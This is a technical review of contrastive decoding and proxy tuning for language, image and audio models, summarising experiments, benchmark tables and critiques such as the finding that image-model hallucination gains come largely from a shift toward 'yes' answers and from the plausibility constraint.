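In the main experiments, the prompts were the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and the continuations were 256 tokens long. The methods compared included typical decoding, which favours sampling tokens about as surprising as expected given the model's uncertainty, and contrastive search, which is a different method from contrastive decoding. The results below are for OPT-13B on Wikipedia. Diversity measures how rarely phrases recur, and coherence measures how similar the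 continuation is in meaning to the prompt.

| | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Top-k (50) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Typical decoding | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive search | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Contrastive decoding produced text that stayed on topic better than text from any other method and was about as varied as text from sampling, except in stories. With GPT-2 XL, its stories scored 0.83 for diversity, compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

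Crowd workers then compared pairs of continuations. On average, they judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical decoding. The ratio to typical decoding varied widely, from about 2 to 1 on stories to 13 to 1 on Wikipedia, both with GPT-2 XL. The ratios for fluency were smaller, 1.4 to 1 against nucleus sampling and 3.5 to 1 against typical decoding, and the workers found nucleus sampling more fluent for GPT-2 XL's stories.

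Contrastive decoding can produce coherent text that is false. From an opening about a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game, it generated text that stayed on the game throughout but described a level editor that the game never had. Nucleus sampling, given the same opening, produced text that drifted into an email and then a monologue about a singer.

The ranking held only briefly, until *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the method directly with contrastive search, which needs only one model. Contrastive search takes the five or six most probable tokens and subtracts a penalty from each one's probability. The penalty, which also discourages repetition, is large if the model's internal representation of the token closely resembles that of any earlier token.

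Four graders compared pairs of GPT-2 XL continuations for 150 prompts and chose the one a person was more likely to have written. They chose contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Yet contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE in all three domains, with 0.91 on Wikipedia against 0.78 for contrastive search. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences, and cited an example where contrastive decoding kept repeating "The Pentagon" and "The drones would likely".

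Su helped develop contrastive search, so the test was not neutral. The study's coherence measure is also unconvincing, because it gives the best scores to greedy decoding, whose output is mostly repetition. But the human judgements were consistent across the domains, and they are stronger evidence than either automatic measure. Contrastive decoding clearly improved on the usual sampling methods of 2022, but a single model with a direct penalty on repetition may have done even better.

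### Reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned to problems that have right answers. They kept the plausibility constraint and changed the score to

(1 + β) × expert logits − β × amateur logits.

In probabilities, this is expert(v) × (expert(v) / amateur(v))^β, rescaled to sum to 1. It has the same form as DExperts without a trained expert, with β as the steering strength. The amateur has no effect when β is 0, and as β grows the method approaches the original contrastive decoding, which uses only the ratio. O'Brien and Lewis used β = 0.5 for most experiments.

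With β at 0.5, the new formula would probably handle both of the 2022 examples even without the constraint. The 37,500-fold ratio for "NetMessage" now multiplies the token's probability by only about 194, giving it a weight of roughly 0.0000006, far below that of "1961". After "unic", "orn" keeps a weight of about 0.99, and a rival with a probability of 0.01 would need a ratio of nearly 10,000 to match it.

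The large model was Meta's LLaMA-65B and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Neither was fine-tuned. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with β at 0.5.

| | LLaMA-65B alone | With the amateur |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| GSM8K, majority vote of 20 answers | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
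| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

Contrastive decoding gained almost six points on GSM8K, which is impressive for a method that needs no training. With β at 1, it raised the HellaSwag score to 88.0, above GPT-3.5's. It did not help with recalling facts or doing arithmetic, though the losses there were small. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, and the 30-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on CommonsenseQA.

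The gains on GSM8K also disappeared when the models had to answer without writing out their steps. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies what the large model has learned better than the small one, so it has nothing to amplify when a task is too hard for both. This would also explain the results on MATH.

"Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models" looked for the source of the improvement by classifying errors on 100 GSM8K questions. With contrastive decoding, misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These differences are too small to prove much. In a larger comparison, of 26,000 sampled answers from each method, contrastive decoding copied less from the question.

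Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9, slightly below the large model's score on its own. Using the same model from a tenth of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0. A small model is therefore just a convenient choice of weaker model, and a partly trained one can work just as well. Using the large model itself as the amateur, prompted with deliberately wrong worked examples, helped much less, with a score of 52.0.

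### The method as a guess about a larger model

Li and colleagues explained their method as removing the small model's faults. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes more specifically that contrastive decoding takes the change in each token's logit from the small model to the large one and extends it linearly. If a token's logit rises between the two, it would probably rise further in an even larger model.

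Let E and A be a token's logits under the large and small models, and let T be the amateur's temperature. The combined logit is E − A/T, which rearranges to

E − A/T = (1 − 1/T) × [E + (E − A)/(T − 1)].

The expression in square brackets starts from the large model's logit and goes further in the direction from A to E. Now assume that each token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The bracket is then exactly the logit of a hypothetical larger model, whose size is given by

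log(hypothetical size) = log(large size) + [log(large size) − log(small size)] / (T − 1).

The factor (1 − 1/T) multiplies every logit equally, so it acts only as a temperature.

For two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, the formula gives a hypothetical model of about 680 billion parameters at T = 2 and about 32 billion at T = 4. In O'Brien and Lewis's version, β replaces 1/(T − 1), so their usual setting corresponds to a model of about 430 billion parameters.

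This account explains several earlier findings. The two models should come from one family, because otherwise their differences reflect training data as well as size. A large size gap helps because a line through two distant points gives a better estimate of the trend. The best temperature depends on the task because the straight-line assumption fits some tasks better than others.

The proof requires T to be above 1, so it covers the 2023 reasoning study but not the original main experiments by Li and colleagues, which used values of 0.5 and 1.0.

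The assumption is also only roughly true. Chang and colleagues compared contrastive decoding on Pythia 6.9B, at its best temperature for each task, with the real Pythia 12B. Pythia 12B gave correct answers a higher probability on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and on two sets of science questions, while contrastive decoding did better on two sets of commonsense questions.

### Why it can miss an obvious answer

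A straight line has no upper limit, and this causes a fault that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "Bees". Both models give that answer a high score, but only the large one also gives a reasonable score to "Invertebrates", which is vaguer and less accurate. The logit for "Invertebrates" therefore rises steeply from the small model to the large one, while the logit for "Bees" has little room to rise, so extending the line favors "Invertebrates".

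With invented numbers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | Bees | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's logit | 8 | 2 |
| Large model's logit | 9 | 7 |
| Combined, with β = 1 | 10 | 12 |

The large model makes "Bees" more than seven times as probable as "Invertebrates", yet the combination picks "Invertebrates". The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because the logit for "Invertebrates" is only 2 lower, which gives it about 14% of the probability of "Bees", above the 10% threshold. A stricter threshold would remove "Invertebrates" but also make the output less varied.

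The proposed fix, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. Training uses a million lines of Wikipedia and includes the models of intermediate size. For each likely token, a small network fits an exponential curve to the probabilities from all the models and estimates the value they approach as size grows without limit. The researchers fine-tune the amateur so that subtracting it from the large model gives those limiting probabilities. Generation still uses only the large model and the amateur.

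Results on QASC, one of the sets of science questions, support this explanation of the fault, which implies that ordinary contrastive decoding does the most damage on questions the small model can already answer correctly. When the prompt included the relevant facts, which made the question easy, the repair lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 5.69 to 5.02. Without the facts, it made almost no difference (7.74 and 7.77).

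In open-ended writing with OPT-6.7B, accuracy improved, with the share of named entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages falling from 38.2% to 34.1%. But severe repetition, which contrastive decoding was meant to fix, rose from 0.8% to 3.4% of continuations. The method also needs a model family with several small models, and many newer families have none.

### Using several amateurs

In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) argue that one small model cannot represent every fault. They use several, such as a small general model, a model trained on informal text and a simple counter of repeated phrases, and combine them in one of two ways.

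The mean penalty subtracts the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities, so a single amateur that assigns a token a very low probability can cancel much of the penalty from the others. The consensus penalty subtracts the steering strength times the fraction of amateurs that rank the token among their top choices. Because it ignores the exact probabilities, it is less sensitive to differences in how confident the amateurs' predictions tend to be.

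Sen and colleagues repeated the 2022 set-up with multiple amateurs and reported better fluency, coherence and diversity than with one. Generation takes longer with each added amateur unless they run in parallel, and users still have to choose the amateurs well. The trigram model failed as an amateur in 2022, which is a reason to be cautious about using the simplest models.

### Image models and the case against the gains

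Many later methods use the same model as both expert and amateur, but give the amateur a damaged input. Developers have applied this widely to models that answer questions about images, because these models often describe objects that aren't there. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the amateur's image, which is expected to make its predictions depend more on patterns from its training text. Subtracting those predictions should leave the part of the expert's prediction that comes from the image. Other versions add a misleading instruction or keep only the least informative parts of the image.

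Developers usually test these methods on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which should be answered yes. The methods raise POPE scores, but *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that the gains don't come from recognizing what is in the image more accurately.

The first proposed explanation is a shift towards "yes" answers. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open image model, answered "yes" to only 39.2% of one set of POPE questions. It did so even less often when the image was noisy, so subtracting its noisy-image predictions made "yes" more likely. The share of "yes" answers rose to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where the model already answered "yes" too often, the same shift lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

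Yin and colleagues then built sham methods that could not improve the model's image recognition. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the first set to 87.6%. Changing every close decision to "yes" raised it to 89.6%, which beat visual contrastive decoding.

The other explanation for the gain is the plausibility constraint. Many papers compare their method with plain sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely answer by chance. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. A threshold of 0.1 removes every answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12%, so the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding. On another set of images, adding only the constraint to sampling raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for visual contrastive decoding. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all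 the gain to the constraint, which is true in some of these comparisons but too strong for others.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the argument in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took the questions to which LLaVA answered "yes" and measured how far the noisy-image contrast moved the score of that answer. The contrast raised the score in 96.5% of the wrong answers, where the object was absent and a useful correction would have lowered it. The average increase was almost as large as for the correct answers. Adding one fixed number to every "yes" score gave better accuracy than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

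Their results for image descriptions are just as damaging. This is the percentage of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object:

| | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% |
| Sampling with only the constraint | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of the contrast, with the constraint | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

The contrast seems to have undone the benefit of the constraint. Bendre and colleagues examined the internal workings of only one model, and the caption measure covers only 80 types of object. But greedy decoding also gave the best captions on the two newer models they tried.

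Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. Developers have continued to publish such methods and report gains on POPE, as in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025), where the amateur is the same model working from shallow visual features. That paper's results don't settle the dispute, because the paper attributes the models' many missed objects to a probable bias towards answering no, and Yin and colleagues would expect a push towards yes to raise the score of a model with that bias.

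The criticism applies less to text. O'Brien and Lewis compared most of their results with greedy decoding, so the constraint cannot explain them. They also tested the constraint alone when taking a majority vote over many sampled answers, and found no benefit. The 2022 experiments by Li and colleagues are weaker evidence, because the baselines did not include sampling with only the constraint. However, they searched for the best-scoring text, and the same kind of search without an amateur produces repetitive text, so the subtraction must explain part of the improvement.

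### Audio models

In audio tasks, a model given a damaged input can sometimes serve as a useful amateur, though not always for the expected reason. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, tested four methods on three models that answer questions about recordings. Of the two best methods, one subtracted the model's output when it was given no audio, and the other subtracted its output when noise was added to the audio. The baseline was greedy decoding, so one of the objections to the image studies does not apply.

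When Lin and colleagues subtracted the output Qwen2.5-Omni produces without the audio, the model's average on SAKURA, a test of recognizing animals, emotions, languages and speakers' gender, rose from 69.6% to 82.7%. The two other models gained at most about three points on SAKURA, and the same method lowered both of their scores on MMAU, a test of reasoning about audio.

The gains differed because the models made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen often output a false statement that it had received no audio, or a guess marked as unsure. The two best methods corrected 41% of the false statements about missing audio and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of Qwen's confident or reasoned errors. The other two models made almost only confident or reasoned errors, so they had less to gain.

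Lin and colleagues traced this to the first word of the answer. Without audio, Qwen gave high probabilities to openings such as "Hmm" and "Sorry", and the subtraction made these less likely. When Qwen had wrongly answered that it heard nothing, changing the first token led to a correct answer in 56% of cases, compared with 10.5% when it stayed the same. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing these openings. This helps the user, but it probably doesn't mean that the model processes audio any better. Lin and colleagues sensibly recommend checking which mistakes a model makes before adding a second run at every token.

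### Cost and faster drafting

O'Brien and Lewis estimated that their small amateur model added only 3.25% to the total computation. When the amateur is the large model itself run on a damaged input, the computation roughly doubles.

However, the amateur adds more delay than its share of the arithmetic would suggest. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 7.0 milliseconds per step. Its amateur, with 1 billion parameters, took 3.8 milliseconds, more than half as long.

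Speculative decoding, which Dekoninck and colleagues used, can recover some of this time by drafting several tokens with little compute and checking them in a batch. Earlier versions for contrastive decoding used the amateur to write the drafts, since it had to run anyway. But contrastive decoding pushes the output away from the amateur's choices, so the amateur's drafts match the output less well as the steering strength rises. The amateur is also slow for a drafter. With two Qwen3 models and a steering strength of 0.5, one of these earlier methods ran at 0.82 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding when summarizing news.

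Liu, Dong and colleagues instead use a very light drafter that imitates the large model, and run the amateur only when checking the drafter's tokens. The program accepts a drafted token if contrastive decoding gives it at least as much probability as the drafter did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the contrastive-decoding probability divided by the drafter's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from those that contrastive decoding gives more probability than the drafter did, in proportion to the difference. The final distribution is therefore exactly the same as in ordinary contrastive decoding, however poor the drafts are.

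The new method was 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average as ordinary contrastive decoding with 8-billion-parameter models, and about twice as fast with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the drafter to imitate the contrastive distribution did not consistently help. At 81% of positions, the two models' log-probabilities for the winning token differed by less than 1, which was usually too small a difference to matter compared with the drafter's own errors.

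Contrastive decoding still slows generation, even with these speedups. On GSM8K, the new method ran at 1.75 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding, while the large model with the same drafter and no amateur reached 2.55 times that speed.

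## Proxy tuning: applying a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

In proxy tuning, Liu and colleagues subtract a small model's logits from those of its fine-tuned version, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts a small model from a large one. They then add the difference for each token to the logits of a large untuned model, which should behave roughly as if it had been fine-tuned too.

Proxy tuning is attractive because fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes far more computing power than fine-tuning one with 7 billion, and outsiders can't do it if the developer keeps the parameters private. Sometimes no new training is needed, as in the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, which combined Meta's ready-made Llama 2 models.

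### Two ways to read the formula

At each token the program computes

softmax(large untuned + small tuned − small untuned),

where each term stands for that model's logits. This is the DExperts formula with the small tuned model as the expert, the small untuned model as the anti-expert and a steering strength of 1. It omits the truncation step that DExperts used. The terms can be grouped as

large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

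or as

small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned).

The upper version applies the small model's fine-tuning to the large model. The bracketed term is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model's logits, and the formula assumes that the same training would have changed the large model's logits by the same amounts. In the lower version, the bracketed term is the difference that size makes between the two untuned models, which contrastive decoding also uses. Here the formula adds that difference to the small tuned model's logits to improve its output.

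Both versions give the same numbers, but they suggest different tests. If proxy tuning is a substitute for fine-tuning the large model, its results should come close to those of a large model fine-tuned directly. If it is a way to improve a small tuned model, it should at least beat that small model, which the user already has and could run alone with much less computation.

The anti-expert also has a different role here. In DExperts it was a model of toxic text, and in contrastive decoding it was a model more prone to bad output than the expert. In proxy tuning it is the baseline for measuring the effect of training, not an example of what to avoid. Emulated fine-tuning, from about the same time, uses the same formula and justifies it by treating the difference between the small models as a reward.

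Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who really caused 9/11?" and an answer that begins "9/11 was really the doing of". The untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gives weight to both "Bush", which continues the conspiracy theory, and the truth. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model assigns a higher probability to "Bush", while its chat version assigns a higher probability to the first pieces of "extremists" and "terrorists". Chat training therefore shifted the small model away from "Bush", and adding the same shift to the larger model is enough to make it answer truthfully.

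### The Llama 2 experiments

Liu and colleagues steered the untuned 13B and 70B models (B stands for billions of parameters), always with the 7B chat model as the expert and the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert. They used greedy decoding and put no worked examples in the prompts.

AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended instructions, and its score is how often the model's answer is preferred to a reference answer. GSM, also known as GSM8K, consists of school math word problems. ToxiGen prompts list hateful statements, and a good model declines to add another. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. It has a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version, in which answers must be both true and informative. All scores are percentages, and higher is better except on ToxiGen.

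| | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA, choice | TruthfulQA, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B untuned | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat model | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
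| 70B chat model | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

The headline result is that proxy tuning closed 91.1% of the gap to the chat model at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. For each test,

gap closed = (proxy-tuned score − untuned score) / (chat model's score − untuned score),

and the headline figures are averages over the five tests. They are impressive, but the average hides a lot. The next table gives the separate percentages, worked out from the scores above. Its last column applies the same measure to the 7B chat model on its own, as if it were an attempt to match the 70B chat model.

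| | 13B proxy-tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 7B chat model alone, against 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95 | 97 | 91 |
| GSM | 77 | 53 | 32 |
| ToxiGen | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, choice | 82 | 65 | 52 |
| TruthfulQA, open | 105 | 121 | 107 |
| Average | 92 | 87 | 76 |

(The averages differ slightly from the published ones.)

At 70B, proxy tuning closed about half the gap in maths, leaving it almost 20 points short. The 121% on open TruthfulQA questions offsets much of this shortfall in the average, but greater truthfulness doesn't help users who need correct calculations. The average also includes 100% on ToxiGen, which the small chat model achieves on its own.

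The last column shows a more serious problem with the 88% figure. The 7B chat model alone would already close about 76% of the gap, because the untuned models score so low. The large model is useful only for the rest. Proxy tuning covered 70% of the distance between the 7B and 70B chat models on AlpacaFarm, but only 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. It still beat the small expert on every benchmark except ToxiGen, where the two differed by 0.1 points. The method therefore works by either measure, but less well than 88% suggests.

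The untuned scores are low partly because the models don't answer in a useful form. In one GSM problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The untuned 13B model answered "$16" with no working. After proxy tuning, it wrote out each step and reached $18. Untuned models can often solve such problems when the prompt includes worked examples. LLaMA-65B, an older model, scored 51.0 on the same test this way in O'Brien and Lewis's experiments. So part of what proxy tuning does is get the large model to work through the problem, which examples in the prompt could also have done.

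The truthfulness result is more surprising. With proxy tuning, 92.3% of the 70B model's open-ended answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model of the same size, and the share of informative answers was only one point lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage knowledge that steering during generation leaves intact. That is possible, but the 7B chat model alone also beat the 70B chat model on the combined measure, and the proxy-tuned model was nine points behind in the multiple-choice version. The advantage may come more from how the small chat model phrases its answers than from what the large model knows.

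### Code and single tasks

Besides chat training, which changes how a model answers, Liu and colleagues tried training that teaches a skill. For programming, the expert was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 7B further on code. They used two benchmarks: CodexEval, in which the model writes a Python function that fits a description, and DS-1000, whose problems come from a question-and-answer site for programmers. A problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

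"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 88,000 TriviaQA questions and on the 7,500 GSM training problems, and used each resulting model as the expert for its own task.

| | CodexEval | DS-1000 | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B expert alone | 68.9 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
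| 13B directly tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B directly tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

On code, proxy tuning improved on the untuned large models but did worse than the small expert, a 7B code model, in three of four comparisons. With the 13B model, it trailed the expert by almost 11 points on DS-1000. It beat the expert only with the 70B model on CodexEval, by less than two points. These results favor using the 7B code model alone when it is available.

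The directly tuned 70B code model scored 20 points higher than the 7B one on CodexEval, so size helps with code when the large model is tuned directly. This counts against Liu and colleagues' guess that general pretraining at a larger scale doesn't help once a model has specialised in a domain. It seems more likely that the benefits of size and of training on code don't simply add together in the logits.

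On the single tasks, the gains from model size and fine-tuning came much closer to adding up. Proxy tuning closed 84.0% of the gap to direct tuning at 13B and 86.9% at 70B. The proxy-tuned 70B model scored 13 points higher than the small maths expert on GSM and nearly matched direct tuning on TriviaQA. The proxy-tuned 13B model, however, beat the small trivia expert by only 0.1 points.

The choice of expert mattered enormously. With the general chat model as its expert, the 70B model solved 32.0% of the GSM problems, and with the maths model it solved 53.9%, slightly more than the 70B chat model. (Later research has tried to transfer much longer chains of reasoning in this way.)

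The training solutions for GSM also have an unusual format, with equations in double angle brackets and the final answer after four hash signs. The large models had not been tuned on these solutions, yet after proxy tuning more than 99.7% of their answers put the result after the hash signs. The offset can therefore make a token the most likely choice even when the large model gives it an extremely low probability. The truncation in DExperts would often have removed such a token before adding the offset.

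### Which tokens change, and by how much

To see where the small models affect the 13B model's predictions, Liu and colleagues took the proxy-tuned model's most probable token at every step and measured how much proxy tuning had raised its probability.

In equations from GSM solutions, tokens to the left of the equals sign gained 0.131 in probability on average, and tokens to the right gained 0.056. In "16 − 3 = 13", for example, choosing to subtract 3 from 16 takes an understanding of the problem, but once that is written, only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, many of the frequent words that gained most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

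Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly changes reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. The word list fits this view well, but the equations are weaker evidence because a capable model already gives the result of 16 − 3 a high probability, so tuning can raise it only slightly.

The steering strength was 1 in all the main experiments. When Liu and colleagues increased it from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. Stronger steering probably makes the model refuse more often, and a refusal can't be false. Users can adjust this trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness without retraining, which is an advantage over fine-tuning, where it is set during training.

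### Recent events and GPT-3.5

Llama 2's parameters are public, so these experiments only simulated working with a model that outsiders cannot train. Liu and colleagues tested a real case by trying to update a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021.

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. It also always started a new reply, so the program could not add a token and request the next one, which limited answers to a single token. The experiment therefore used multiple-choice questions about the news from June 2022 to December 2023, with A, B, C or D as the answer. Only those four tokens had to match between the models, and the program adjusted whichever of them appeared in the top five.

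The expert was Llama 2 7B, trained further on ten articles found by web search for each question. This training raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the trained and original Llama models' token scores to GPT-3.5's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The improvement is small but statistically solid, since there were 3,531 questions, and it is interesting that two much weaker models could improve GPT-3.5 at all. GPT-3.5 gained about a quarter as much as the expert had. The conditions were favorable, because the expert had trained on articles that the researchers found by searching for the test questions. They describe this as a stand-in for training on recent web pages in general. Someone who had the right articles could have put them in the prompt instead, which would probably have worked better.

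### Training the small model for the job it will do

Ordinary proxy tuning trains the small model to give correct answers by itself. This training doesn't account for the model's later use as one of three terms in a sum.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. In the small untuned model, the wrong answer's logit is higher by 1. After training, the right answer's logit is higher by 1, so training has shifted the difference by 2, which is enough to correct the small model. In the large untuned model, the wrong answer's logit is higher by 3. Adding the shift of 2 leaves it higher by 1, so the combination still gets the question wrong, although the small tuned model alone would have been right.

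Consistent Proxy Tuning, which He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, proposed, trains the small model on the sum. For each training example, the program computes

small model in training + c × (large untuned − small untuned),

measures how wrong this combined prediction is, and changes only the parameters of the small model in training. The other two models stay frozen. The number c controls how strongly the difference between the untuned models counts. Ordinary proxy tuning is the special case in which c is 0 during training and 1 afterwards, whereas He and colleagues set it to 1 both times. In the made-up case, training would go on pushing until the small model preferred the right answer by more than 2, which is enough to outweigh the large model's mistake.

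They tested this with Llama 2 7B and 13B on six tasks, using LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. These are the accuracies on three of the tasks and the average over all six:

| | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B tuned, alone | 60.03 | 47.16 | 75.84 | 70.62 |
| 13B untuned | 36.76 | 53.85 | 35.71 | 54.89 |
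| 13B, proxy tuning | 61.52 | 50.17 | 74.04 | 70.58 |
| 13B, Consistent Proxy Tuning | 62.79 | 55.85 | 76.41 | 72.99 |
| 13B directly tuned | 66.58 | 66.22 | 81.90 | 76.49 |

On average, plain proxy tuning did no better than the small model alone, and it did worse on three of the six tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it made the 13B model less accurate. With consistent training, the combination beat the small model on every task and closed about 40% of the performance gap between the directly tuned small and large models.

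He and colleagues also varied c separately for training and use. Accuracy was highest when the two values were close. On ARC-Challenge, it was about 58% when both values were 2.0, but 32% when they trained with 0.2 and then used 2.0. This is good evidence for their explanation, because a general benefit from the extra models would not depend on whether the two values matched. They suggest setting c to about 1.2 or more.

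The method does not depend on text and works for image classification, as long as the large and small models choose from the same list of categories. He et al. tested it with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and average accuracy over eight image datasets rose from 77.17% with plain proxy tuning to 78.41%.

### Training with fewer queries

Consistent Proxy Tuning needs the large model's output for every training example, which costs money if a company charges for each query. The large model doesn't change during training, so the program can store each output and reuse it, as He and colleagues point out. Even one query per example can still be expensive, because some training sets have hundreds of thousands of examples.

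Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, reduced the number of queries by replacing the large model with an imitation during training. Their method has four steps:

1. The program selects roughly 1% of the training examples. It keeps an example only if both its text and the small untuned model's output for it differ enough from those of every example chosen so far.
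2. It queries the large model on these examples alone.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts values for a new example from its similarity to known ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It trains the small model as in Consistent Proxy Tuning, with the Gaussian process in the large model's place, and queries the real model only when the uncertainty is too high.

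After training, the real large model is used again. The table shows average accuracy over eleven tasks for four pairs of models. The Mistral pair is two versions of one 7B model, and the DeepSeek models are smaller ones trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Mistral, both 7B | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | DeepSeek, 14B and 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model before task training | 55.92 | 77.22 | 84.86 | 79.26 |
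| Small model fully tuned, alone | 85.33 | 87.53 | 90.81 | 90.81 |
| Proxy tuning | 84.92 | 81.85 | 84.03 | 87.46 |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning | 86.41 | 86.75 | 91.76 | 92.75 |
| Gaussian-process version | 86.85 | 87.16 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
| Large model fully tuned | 88.58 | 90.38 | 92.56 | 94.08 |

The Gaussian-process version was about as accurate as Consistent Proxy Tuning, which uses one query per training example, but needed only 1.38% to 1.58% as many queries. Xie and colleagues present this as the main result.

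The table also shows that plain proxy tuning was less accurate in all four pairs than the small model fully tuned and used alone. With Qwen3, it was also slightly less accurate than the large model with no task training. Qwen3-14B was already good at these tasks, so an offset learned from a different model's mistakes had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The encouraging Llama 2 results of 2024 came from large models that scored very badly until something made them answer properly.

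Even the improved methods beat the small model by only between one and two points for three of the pairs, and they don't beat it for Mistral. Most of the tasks also involve choosing from a short list of answers, so it isn't clear how well the result carries over to long texts.

In one of Xie and colleagues' own tests, which involved judging whether sentences are grammatical, the method remained accurate when the Gaussian process had seen the large model's output for just two of the 8,551 training examples. They suggest that the imitation captures broad patterns in the outputs and that its errors may act as useful noise in training. But the result raises a further doubt, because if two examples are enough, the small model can't be learning much about what this particular large model gets right and wrong.

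### Models with different vocabularies

The three models can come from different families, but they must share a vocabulary. Few unrelated models do, so a developer usually can't apply one company's fine-tuning to another company's large model.

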